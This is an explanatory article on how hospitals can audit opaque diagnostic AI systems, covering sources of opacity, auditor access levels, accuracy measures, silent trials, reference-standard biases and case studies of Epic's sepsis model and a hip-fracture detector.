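# How hospitals can audit large diagnostic AI systems whose workings few people understand

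## Why are large diagnostic programs hard to inspect?

Diagnostic AI programs use information about a patient, such as blood results, a scan or a written history, to estimate which disease the patient has or may soon develop. Hospitals use them to warn staff about patients who are getting worse and to pick out suspicious scans. Most people who act on these estimates cannot follow how the program reached them, a problem known as opacity. An audit is a planned examination of a program's behaviour, design and records to find ways it could harm patients. How much an audit can uncover depends largely on why the program is opaque to staff and on what its maker is willing to share.

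### Three kinds of program

A risk score reduces a patient's health record to one number. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic record software, makes one for sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version, which Epic released in 2022, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. This version gives each patient a score between 0 and 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. It uses boosted trees. Each tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the record, fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees, and the program adds up their outputs. According to Epic, 731 hospitals used this version in August 2025.

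*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 interview and focus-group studies, some of them with staff who already worked with programs that look for strokes or for lung nodules (small spots that may be early cancers). Developers typically build such a program by training a neural network on the pixels of thousands of scans, each labeled with the right answer. After each batch of scans, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error. The weights are numbers that determine how each layer of the network combines the output of the previous layer. The finished network may hold millions of weights, but it contains no written description of a nodule.

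The newest kind uses a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, to question, test and diagnose in several steps. In Microsoft's MAI-DxO, for example, one language model plays five doctors (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*). One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases, another picks tests that would separate them, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth watches the cost, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The panel then asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. On 304 difficult published cases, the system was 80% accurate when it used OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 20% for a group of generalist physicians.

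Microsoft published a newer version in October 2026. It scored 83% on complex cases, against 36% for generalists who could look things up, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). These results come from simulated consultations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that they do not show what happens to patients and that a hospital study is still being planned.

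### Where the opacity comes from

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016): deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the way machine-learning programs work at scale. Medical writers still use much the same list. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* adds that the distinction matters in practice because regulation can reduce secrecy and education can reduce illiteracy, while the third source, complexity, is inherent in the method.

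Secrecy can make even a very simple program opaque. Logistic regression, a standard tool of medical statistics, multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. A nurse with the list of weights and a calculator could redo the sum for any patient, and a pharmacist who saw the list could object to an input that made no medical sense. Hospitals that used the first Epic Sepsis Model, a proprietary formula of this type, did not have the list, so their staff could do neither. This kind of opacity is easy to fix, at least technically, because the maker could print the weights on a sheet of paper.

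But a printed sheet helps only people who can understand it. Misra, Keane and Hogg (2024), in *How should we train clinicians for artificial intelligence in healthcare?*, cite a review of 71 British postgraduate medical curricula that found that they covered few digital skills. In one of the studies that Kuo and colleagues reviewed, researchers interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at an American hospital that used a machine-learning program for sepsis. The staff did not understand how the program differed from conventional decision-support software, but they were broadly willing to trust it.

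Misra and colleagues want a few hours of basic teaching for all clinicians, training on specific products for those who use them, and a small group of "clinical champions" who know both the medicine and the technology well. They think a clinician often does not need to know why a program made an error, as long as the hospital chose a product with good published evidence and the clinician can spot the signs that something has gone wrong. That seems right for a doctor on a ward, but it makes hospitals depend heavily on the champions, who are scarce and whom vendors may hire away.

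Even when the maker has disclosed everything and the reader is an expert, a large diagnostic program is hard to inspect because it is so complex. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* borrows two terms for this problem from Anders Søgaard. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the program's particular weights; tiny changes in the data, even in their order, can lead to different ones. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why a given input leads to a given output, which troubles a doctor who wants to know why a patient has a high score. Each step of the calculation is ordinary arithmetic that anyone could check, but there are too many steps, and a single weight rarely corresponds to anything a doctor would recognise. Watson and colleagues, quoted in *Ethics of AI in Radiology*, called such programs "oracular inference engines".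 The phrase is slightly too strong, since specialists can partly recover how a model reached its output with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the model's internal activity as a few active features that people then try to name.

Older medical programs did not have this problem. In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, which suggested which bacteria were likely causing a serious infection and which antibiotics to use. It used several hundred if-then rules that the team had written with medical experts. When MYCIN prompted the doctor for information, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing HOW displayed the rules behind a conclusion. The rules showed how MYCIN reached its conclusions, but not whether the rules themselves were medically correct, so MYCIN also needed testing. A program that learns from data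 has no such list of rules, because nobody wrote them.

A fourth source of opacity, outside Burrell's three headings, is that knowledge of the program may be split among different teams. The sepsis score is a mild case. Epic designed the trees, but each of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied ran a version whose parameters had been fine-tuned on its own past patients. Epic's engineers know the method, the hospital's data staff know how blood results get into the record and how late they arrive, and the nurses know what they do when an alert comes up. All of them can miss an error that starts in one place and appears in another.

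With MAI-DxO, the split is between companies. Microsoft wrote the five roles, and OpenAI trained the o3 model that played them in the 2025 tests. IT之家 reports that much of the newer version's improvement comes from stronger underlying models, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing best. Much of the diagnostic skill therefore comes from a model that Microsoft did not train, and changing that model could alter the system's behaviour even if Microsoft's instructions stayed the same. Even if everyone involved were open and competent, an auditor would have to talk to at least three organisations, including the hospital, to work out how the system reached one diagnosis.

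### What an auditor may see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts audits by what the auditor can access. Black-box access lets the auditor enter questions and read the answers. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the program's weights and internal activity and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the program, including documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results. A hospital does better to treat documentation and training data separately, since a vendor may provide a manual but refuse to share the data.

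| Access | What the auditor can do with it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Run past or invented patients through the program and count the errors; change one input and watch the score | Rare failures that no test case happens to trigger; the program's separate components |
| Documentation | Compare the developer's patients with the hospital's own; aim new tests at whatever the developer did not test | Anything the developer left out or got wrong |
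| Training data | Trace errors to wrong labels or missing groups of patients; find test cases that the program has already met | How the program uses what it learned |
| Code and weights | Search systematically for inputs that make the program fail; study its internal activity; retrain it on new examples | The training data, unless the maker adds them; usually a full account of the route from input to answer |

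The rows are not cumulative. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an auditor who gets the weights and source code typically still does not get the training data. This matters for language models because the test cases may have been in their training data, and the models may be reproducing memorized answers. Nori and colleagues partly addressed this problem by holding back the 56 newest of their 304 cases, many of which had appeared after the training cut-off dates of the models they tested. An auditor with the training data could search it for the cases directly.

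*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that any audit should at least examine a system's answers, because they come from the actual system and show how it behaves in practice, whatever is going on inside. Google went further in 2021, while lobbying on the European Union's AI Act, and claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Their main objection is that a finite number of questions can prove that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, prove that none does. They add that a developer who knows the test in advance can correct the answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

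The two positions are easier for a hospital to reconcile than they look. A hospital that runs a program on its own patients already has the program's answers, usually without asking the vendor for anything, and it would be foolish not to count them. But a count that finds no problems doesn't prove that no dangerous case exists.

Vendors resist deeper access partly because they fear leaks, but there are known ways to limit that risk. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or having them work on site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes giving general auditors the policies and governance records, while technical evaluators examine the weights in a clean room with no outside network and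 no way to export data. The proposal is for large AI developers, but a hospital could ask for something similar in a contract if it had a technical evaluator to send.

### What the answers alone can measure

The program's answers are enough to calculate the usual measures of diagnostic accuracy if someone knows what each patient really had. Hospitals establish this with a reference standard, the best available independent evidence, such as a biopsy, a culture or an expert panel.

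Suppose a program scores 1,000 patients, 40 of whom have the disease. It raises an alert for every patient whose score is above a chosen value, the alert threshold. Suppose also that its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, is 60%, and its specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, is 90%. These rates give the following counts.

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
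|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| No alert | 16 | 864 | 880 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Staff will answer 120 alerts, and 24 of them will be right. This share, 24 out of 120 or 20%, is the positive predictive value (PPV). Many people find it surprisingly low for a program with 90% specificity. The reason is that the healthy group is 24 times the size of the ill group, so that a small share of it still makes a large number. In general,

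PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)),

where p is the share of patients who have the disease. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 120 true alerts and 80 false ones, and the PPV would be 60%. The invented figures are not far from real ones. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues found a PPV between 13% and 26%.

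Accuracy, the share of patients the program classifies correctly, is a poor measure of performance when a disease is rare. The program in the example classifies 888 of 1,000 patients correctly. A program that never raised an alert would classify 960 correctly while missing all 40 patients who have the disease.

Moving the alert threshold trades missed cases against false alerts. A lower threshold might find 32 of the 40 ill patients but double the false alerts to 192, which raises sensitivity to 80% and cuts specificity to 80% and the PPV to about 14%. Setting the threshold means deciding how many false alerts are acceptable to avoid one missed case, and that decision is the hospital's as much as the vendor's. The same score can also mean different things at different hospitals. In the study by Wong and colleagues, catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at the University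 of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it. It does not depend on any threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the example, 40 ill and 960 healthy patients can be paired in 40 × 960 = 38,400 ways. An AUROC of 0.85 means that the ill patient has the higher score in 32,640 of these pairs, with a tie counted as half.

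The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't detect errors in their size. Those errors affect calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and how often the disease occurs. If a well-calibrated program gives 100 patients a risk of 10% each, about 10 of them should turn out to have the disease. Halving all of the program's predicted risks would leave its AUROC unchanged but make it poorly calibrated, and a doctor who relied on its predictions would underestimate the danger.

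These measures suit programs that produce a score for one disease. If a program writes out a diagnosis instead, evaluators first need a rule for what counts as a match. Nori and colleagues had a second language model grade each answer from 1 to 5 against the published diagnosis. They counted 4 and 5 as correct, reasoning that treatment would remain largely the same. Their 80% therefore includes answers that miss or slightly misstate a secondary detail. All the cases came from a series about patients who had something to diagnose, so the figure doesn't measure how often the program would find a disease in a healthy person.

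## How can staff check the program's answers against independent tests?

To test a program fairly, staff have to collect its answers and the reference standard separately, so that neither influences the other. Most misleading results come from flaws in how patients were chosen or in the evidence about their diseases.

### Fixing the question and choosing the patients

Staff first write down which disease the program should find, in which patients, how far ahead, and what score counts as an alert. These choices can greatly change the result. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports on the first Epic Sepsis Model in two county emergency departments. Of 7,183 visits with an alert, 2,253 (31%) involved sepsis. When the researchers counted only sepsis within a six-hour window, the positive predictive value was 7.6%. The second figure probably matters more to a nurse who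 has just received an alert.

Staff also have to decide whether to count one score per patient or every score, since a program that recalculates every few minutes produces hundreds of scores for one patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 hospitalizations both ways. Using each patient's highest score before sepsis began, the AUROC was 0.86, which describes how well the program sorts patients over a whole stay. Counting every score separately gave 0.62, which describes how much a doctor can learn from the current score.

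Staff need to set the alert threshold before anyone sees the results. If they try twenty thresholds and report the best one, they will partly be fitting the threshold to chance features of that group of patients. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found one whose researchers had tuned the threshold on the test patients.

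Next, staff take every eligible patient over a set period, in order of arrival. If they pick textbook cases and obviously healthy people, they leave out the doubtful patients for whom a program would be most useful. Even a complete sample can make a program look better than it is if many of the patients are easy to rule out. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covered 198,494 visits to nine American hospitals, and the patient went home from the emergency department in 68% of those visits. The AUROC was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. A hospital that wants alerts only on its wards should look at the lower figure.

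### Silent running

The next step is silent running (also called a silent trial or shadow mode), in which the program scores live patients but the staff caring for them cannot see the scores. Hiding the scores protects patients from an untested program and keeps the scores from influencing the test results. Doctors who saw a high score might order extra tests or start treatment early, and successful treatment could make a correct alert look false.

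*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes what this step can catch. Their team at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto had built a program to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage that would need surgery. The program's AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, which the team had kept out of training. The team had set the alert threshold in advance, aiming for 90% sensitivity because it considered a missed blockage especially harmful.

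From August to December 2020, doctors treated new patients as usual while a separate research team ran the program on the patients' images. The AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. The program classified every kidney as blocked, which gave it a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so checking sensitivity alone would have missed the failure.

The main cause of the low AUROC was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and this difference affected the program's output even after the same cropping and adjustment. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.84. The team had first suspected the new patients, who were younger and differed in which side was affected, but giving the program each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

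The team had used the patients from the silent run to repair the program, so those patients could no longer provide a fair test. The team retrained the program on both groups of patients and ran it silently on a third, where its AUROC was 0.92. Hospitals that adjust a program after a disappointing silent run also need to test it on new patients.

The method also works for commercial products. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British evaluation in which radiologists could not see the program's output and researchers reviewed it afterwards. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, argue generally for evaluating programs locally. But silent running measures only accuracy. Dutta and colleagues point out that good results don't show that patients will benefit, since nobody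 has acted on the alerts yet.

### What "independent" requires

The people who decide what each patient had should use written criteria and not know the program's answer. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, a heart-screening study that did not involve AI, is a good example. A panel of seven experts reviewed the confirming heart scans without seeing the screening results. At least two members read each scan, and a third settled any disagreement.

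If the staff who decide the correct diagnosis can see the program's output, that output can become part of the evidence they use to judge the program. Suppose a radiologist sees a mark that the program has placed on a scan and records a nodule there because of it. The mark is then counted as correct partly because it influenced the radiologist. This is called incorporation bias, and hiding the output from those staff prevents it.

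Hiding the program's output from the judges does not help if both rely on the same flawed input. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of programs that look for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 34 of them, the reference standard was a person's reading of the same image, or the reviewers could not determine what it was. If the inflammation does not show up on an X-ray, the program and the dentist both miss it, and the researchers count the miss as a correct negative. Some writers treat this as a form of incorporation bias, but Alkhattab and Bokhary keep it separate because the remedy is different. The judges need information that the program did not have, such as a CT scan or a tissue sample.

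The difference can be large. In a study of human cadavers that they cite, readers of a single digital X-ray found only 27% of the lesions that showed up under a microscope, while readers of CT scans found 89%. Alkhattab and Bokhary use such figures to work out what a reported sensitivity would mean if a program simply reproduced the readers' judgments:

true sensitivity = (a × h) + (1 − b) × (1 − h),

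where a and b are the program's sensitivity and specificity against the readers, and h is the readers' own sensitivity against the disease. The first term covers lesions that the readers found and the program found too. The second covers lesions that the readers missed but the program flagged by accident, at its usual rate of false alarms. With a = 0.90, b = 0.98 and h = 0.27, the result is 0.243 + 0.015, or about 26%. A program advertised as 90% sensitive would miss about three-quarters of the disease.

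That hypothetical scenario can't be used to correct a published figure, because a real program might notice lesions that people overlook. But two studies of one family of commercial dental software provide some evidence. Its sensitivity was 92.3% when compared with people reading the same X-rays, and 47.9% when compared with specialists reading CT scans without seeing the program's answers. The studies also differed in size, patients and design, so the reference standard may explain only part of the gap. If a vendor claims only that its program finds shadows visible on an X-ray, an expert reading of that X-ray is a fair test.

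*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 131 studies of commercial programs that read eye images. Only 38% of the studies were independent of the manufacturer, and 22% compared the program with human readers and used no other reference standard. A hospital that runs its own test gets a result independent of the manufacturer, but it can easily repeat the problem of relying on human readers alone.

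### When only flagged patients get the confirming test

Confirming tests cost money and can hurt patients, so hospitals are tempted to give them only to patients whom the program flags. The resulting error is called verification bias. In the earlier example, 40 of 1,000 patients were ill, and the program flagged 24 of them along with 96 healthy patients. If only those 120 patients get the test, nobody discovers the 16 ill patients whom the program missed, and it appears to have found every ill patient when it found only 24 of 40.

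| Who gets the confirming test | Ill patients found, flagged + unflagged | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 patients | 24 + 16 | 60% | 90% |
| The 120 flagged patients; staff count the rest as healthy | 24 + 0 | 100% | 90% |
| The 120 flagged patients and a random 110 of the rest, without correction | 24 + 2 | 92% | 53% |
| The same 230 patients, with each unflagged patient counted eight times | 24 + 16 | 60% | 90% |

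The PPV is 20% in every row because it depends only on flagged patients, all of whom get the test. The last two rows show the usual remedy, which is to test a random sample of the unflagged patients, here one in eight, and count each one as eight. Without that weighting, the specificity looks much too low because most of the healthy patients are missing from the count. The heart-screening researchers tested every child with a positive screen and a random sample of the others, then used a statistical model to estimate the disease status of the untested children.

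The correction relies on very few patients. In the example, the sample contains two missed cases on average. If it contained one, staff would estimate the sensitivity at 75%, and if it contained four, they would estimate it at 43%. A larger sample would make the estimate vary less. The sample must also be random, because a sample of the unflagged patients whom doctors were worried about would contain too many ill people.

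Sometimes doctors can't justify the confirming test in people who seem well. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* describes this problem with thyroid nodules. Researchers generally had tissue results only for nodules that surgeons had removed, and left out those that doctors were watching, which were probably less often cancerous. Leaving them out inflates the PPV here too.

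For slow diseases, staff can instead follow the patients the program didn't flag to see who becomes ill, for example by checking a cancer registry for later diagnoses. Some of the cancers found this way will have started after the scan, so staff need to decide in advance how long to follow patients.

### When the reference standard is uncertain

Many diseases have no definitive test. Doctors diagnose sepsis, for example, from a combination of signs, and experts disagree about which combination to use. Dutta and colleagues judged the same set of silent scores by three established definitions of sepsis. They counted 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, 3,881 under a definition for public health surveillance, and 2,366 under a definition based on the American rules for hospital quality reports. The AUROC was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively, and the PPV at an alert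 threshold of 9 was 11.4%, 5.9% and 6.8%. The definition with the highest AUROC did not have the highest PPV.

Timing is uncertain as well. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. If a program raised an alert 3 hours before the patient met the definition, researchers would count it as early, although many of these clinicians would already have started treatment.

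Imaging has similar problems. In one study that Alkhattab and Bokhary cite, two specialists read 1,717 dental X-rays independently and disagreed about 22% of the teeth. A panel can settle such disagreements, but it can't recover information the X-ray doesn't contain. A hospital can at least choose the definition that matches what it wants the program to do, repeat the calculation with a second definition, and report how often its judges disagreed before reaching a verdict.

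### How many patients are enough

Once staff have calculated the program's sensitivity, specificity and PPV, they should also work out how far chance could have moved each figure. Suppose the program catches 45 of 50 patients with the disease. Its observed sensitivity is 90%, but another 50 patients might have given a different result. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, has the limits

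(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n is the number of ill patients, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 50, the limits are about 79% and 96%. The program might miss one ill patient in 25 or one in 5. Catching 450 of 500 would narrow the interval to about 87% to 92%.

A hospital that sees no errors in 300 independent cases still can't rule out a true error rate of about 1%. A program with that error rate would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting all 300 right. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after n cases without an error is 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

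Only patients with the disease count toward sensitivity. If 4% of patients have it, staff need about 1,250 consecutive patients to get 50 cases and 12,500 to get 500. Breast cancer is even rarer in screening. According to Sossavi and colleagues, 10,000 screens typically find about 50 cancers. They consider that enough to measure how many cancers a screening service finds per thousand women, but it would leave the sensitivity as uncertain as in the example above. Scoring the same patients repeatedly doesn't solve the problem, because it adds no new cases.

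Small hospitals may never collect enough cases alone. The two smallest hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues together had 11,215 visits in less than six months, but only 19 cases of sepsis under the quality-report definition. Such hospitals could pool their results, as long as they also look at each site separately. Staff should calculate how many patients they need before they start a test. Only 22% of the eye-imaging studies in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* included such a calculation. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) provides a checklist for publishing such studies, which a hospital could also use to plan one.

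### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the first Epic Sepsis Model when researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it in 2021. Epic had built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It was a penalized logistic regression, which keeps weights small unless the data strongly support larger ones, and its inputs included antibiotics. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so the model could raise a patient's score because a doctor had noticed the problem first.

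Karandeep Singh and his colleagues at Michigan analyzed Epic's sepsis scores from 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis by a combination of federal surveillance criteria, diagnosis codes and signs of organ trouble. Their hospital raised an alert at a score of 6, within the range that Epic suggested.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
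| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sensitivity was 33% and the specificity 83%. The PPV was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents and other results that it had reported with health systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Chance can't explain the gap, because with 2,552 cases the 95% interval ran only from 0.62 to 0.64.

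Singh blamed the reference standard. He told Malcom, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model trained that way learns to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians will recognise, and when. Dutta and colleagues cite a study from another hospital that fits this explanation. In that study, Cull and colleagues defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for the same model. The hospital also saw 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after it turned the alerts on, but Dutta and colleagues warn that this may be because staff started to record milder cases.

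Epic replied that the Michigan researchers had not allowed for the tuning that hospitals should do before launch. It said that their threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wanted to flag as many possible cases as it could, while a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alerts. That is true, but a higher threshold can't find more patients, and the model had already missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. The threshold also doesn't affect the AUROC. Epic denied that the formula was secret, saying that administrators at customer hospitals could see the whole formula and its inputs. If so, some of the opacity lay within the hospitals, between the administrators who could see the formula and the ward staff who received the alerts.

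The Michigan team also checked how often the model's alerts could have given doctors new information. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. Those 183 made up 7% of all the patients with sepsis.

A second Michigan team, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), followed up on that problem in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They examined 77,582 hospitalizations, 3,766 of them with sepsis, to find out whether the model was repeating doctors' suspicions. They searched the records for four signs that doctors suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, and a test for lactate, a substance that builds up when organs lack oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The researchers then took each patient's highest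 score up to a chosen cut-off time, and repeated the calculation with earlier and earlier cut-offs.

| Scores that counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first sign of testing or treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row suggests that the program works well, but it includes scores from after the sepsis had begun. In the last row, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Among the single signs, leaving out scores from after a blood culture order lowered the AUROC most, to 0.53. Doctors order cultures when they strongly suspect an infection. With only the scores from before fluids were given, the AUROC was 0.61, barely lower than in the second row. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for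 early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said that some of the model's data probably encoded clinicians' suspicion, perhaps by accident.

Another possible explanation is that the model had less data early in a stay. The typical patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 on meeting the definition. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but none of the doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so having less data early on probably explains part of the loss. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, as one would expect if it also relied on the doctors' actions.

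Both studies come from one medical centre and cover overlapping periods, so they do not independently confirm each other. In the county emergency departments, which provide outside evidence, the median alert came 0 minutes before sepsis began, and the sensitivity within the six-hour window was 14.7%. Epic's second version performed better when Dutta and colleagues applied similar cut-offs. Any hospital that stores each score and each order with its time can run this check on its own sepsis program without access to the formula.

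## How can staff find failures that a good average score hides?

A program can have an excellent average score and still be unsafe for one kind of patient. If 1.5% of patients have deformed bones and the program misreads half of their X-rays, those mistakes add only 0.75 percentage points to its overall error rate, an increase that is easy to miss in the total. To find such failures, staff have to read individual mistakes, compare error rates between groups of patients, and test the program on cases it might misread.

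### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, set out a procedure for finding these failures that both hospitals and developers can follow. They adapted it from Raji and colleagues' general framework for auditing AI. It relies heavily on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail and the consequences of each failure. A failure mode is a tendency to go wrong under particular conditions, not a single mistake. Liu and colleagues also count a correct answer as an error if the program clearly reached it in a flawed way, because the program will probably get later patients wrong.

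| Step | What the auditors do | What they have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Define the clinical task | State which disease, patients and users the program is for and what benefit the hospital expects; name outcomes that must never happen | Statements of intended use and intended impact |
| Map the parts that could fail | Follow the data from the scanner to the program, and the answer from the program to the treatment | Diagrams of the data flow and the clinical pathway; a list of possible failures |
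| Rank the consequences | Score each possible failure for severity, frequency and the chance that staff would catch it in time | A ranked list of risks |
| Collect the evidence | Gather test cases, descriptions of the training data, earlier evaluations and the program's version details | A completed checklist of records |
| Test | Analyse errors, compare subgroups and try to make the program fail | Failure modes, with an error rate for each where possible |
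| Decide what to do | Choose whether to continue, add human checks, restrict the program or withdraw it | A summary report and a date for the next audit |

Engineers usually rank failures by multiplying their severity and frequency scores. If each score runs from 1 to 4, a rare mistake that could kill someone gets 4 × 1 = 4, the same score as a harmless one that happens several times a day. Liu and colleagues therefore warn against treating the number as a measure of safety or setting a pass mark. The number only helps auditors decide what to test first, and they would be wise to test possibly fatal failures whatever their rank.

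The testing step has three parts, including exploratory error analysis and subgroup testing. In exploratory error analysis, a clinician reads every missed case and false alarm, along with some cases the program got right, and looks for what the errors have in common. In subgroup testing, auditors recalculate error rates for groups they chose in advance. Age and sex are easy to test because the hospital already records them, but for a group such as "patients with a chest drain", somebody usually has to go back and label the scans.

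Adversarial testing means giving the program difficult real cases, or altered ones, that might make it fail. Liu and colleagues cite a COVID-19 program for chest X-rays that researchers could mislead with the markers that show left and right and the position of the patient's shoulders. With a language model, specialists can reword a question and see whether the answer changes.

Liu and colleagues think auditors can get most of the benefit of seeing a system's code and weights by running new cases through it and reading the answers. They give the training data low priority because a program can make almost no errors on that data and still fail elsewhere. A written description of the data is often more useful because it may show which patients were missing. Casper and colleagues argued for much deeper access, but they had all kinds of AI in mind. Liu and colleagues are probably right about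 error analysis and subgroup testing, but some adversarial tests need the weights.

### The hip-fracture detector

In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) applied the procedure to their own neural network, which looks for fractures at the top of the thigh bone. They had trained it on 45,786 hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. They expected it to shorten the wait for admission and surgery and to avoid unnecessary scans. They ranked the risks only by severity and frequency, because staff could not easily have caught most of the failures in time.

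On 200 hips with a fracture and 200 without, the program's AUROC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. The team had set an alert threshold of 0.62 in advance, and at that threshold the program's sensitivity was 95.5% and its specificity 99.5%. The reference standard was strong because surgery had confirmed most of the fractures.

The team then ran the program on 81 X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center in California. The AUROC was still 0.980, but the sensitivity at the same threshold fell to 75%, so the program missed 10 of 40 fractures. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% Wilson interval for sensitivity is 60% to 86% at Stanford and 92% to 98% in Adelaide. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues judged the program clinically unusable at Stanford with that threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 brought the sensitivity back to 97.4%, with a specificity of 87.8%,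 but they had chosen the new threshold on the same 81 X-rays, so it would need a test on other patients.

The program made only ten errors in the Adelaide test: nine missed fractures and one false alarm. A radiologist examined them all and noticed that hips with abnormal bones or joints came up too often. The team went back through all 400 X-rays and found six with severe deformities of the hip joint or signs of Paget's disease, which disrupts the normal structure of bone. The program had misread three of the six.

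Another error was a missed fracture in which the broken bone was far out of place, which a doctor would easily see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that the displaced pieces happened to form a smooth curve like one that radiologists look for in a healthy hip, but they acknowledge that one case isn't enough to confirm this. They found no pattern in the remaining six errors.

The planned subgroup tests had revealed neither problem. The AUROC was at least 0.988 in every age group. For moderately and severely displaced fractures it was 1.000, better than the radiologists' figures. But a fracture can score higher than every healthy hip and still fall below the alert threshold. Auditors who compare subgroups should therefore count the missed cases at the threshold the hospital will use.

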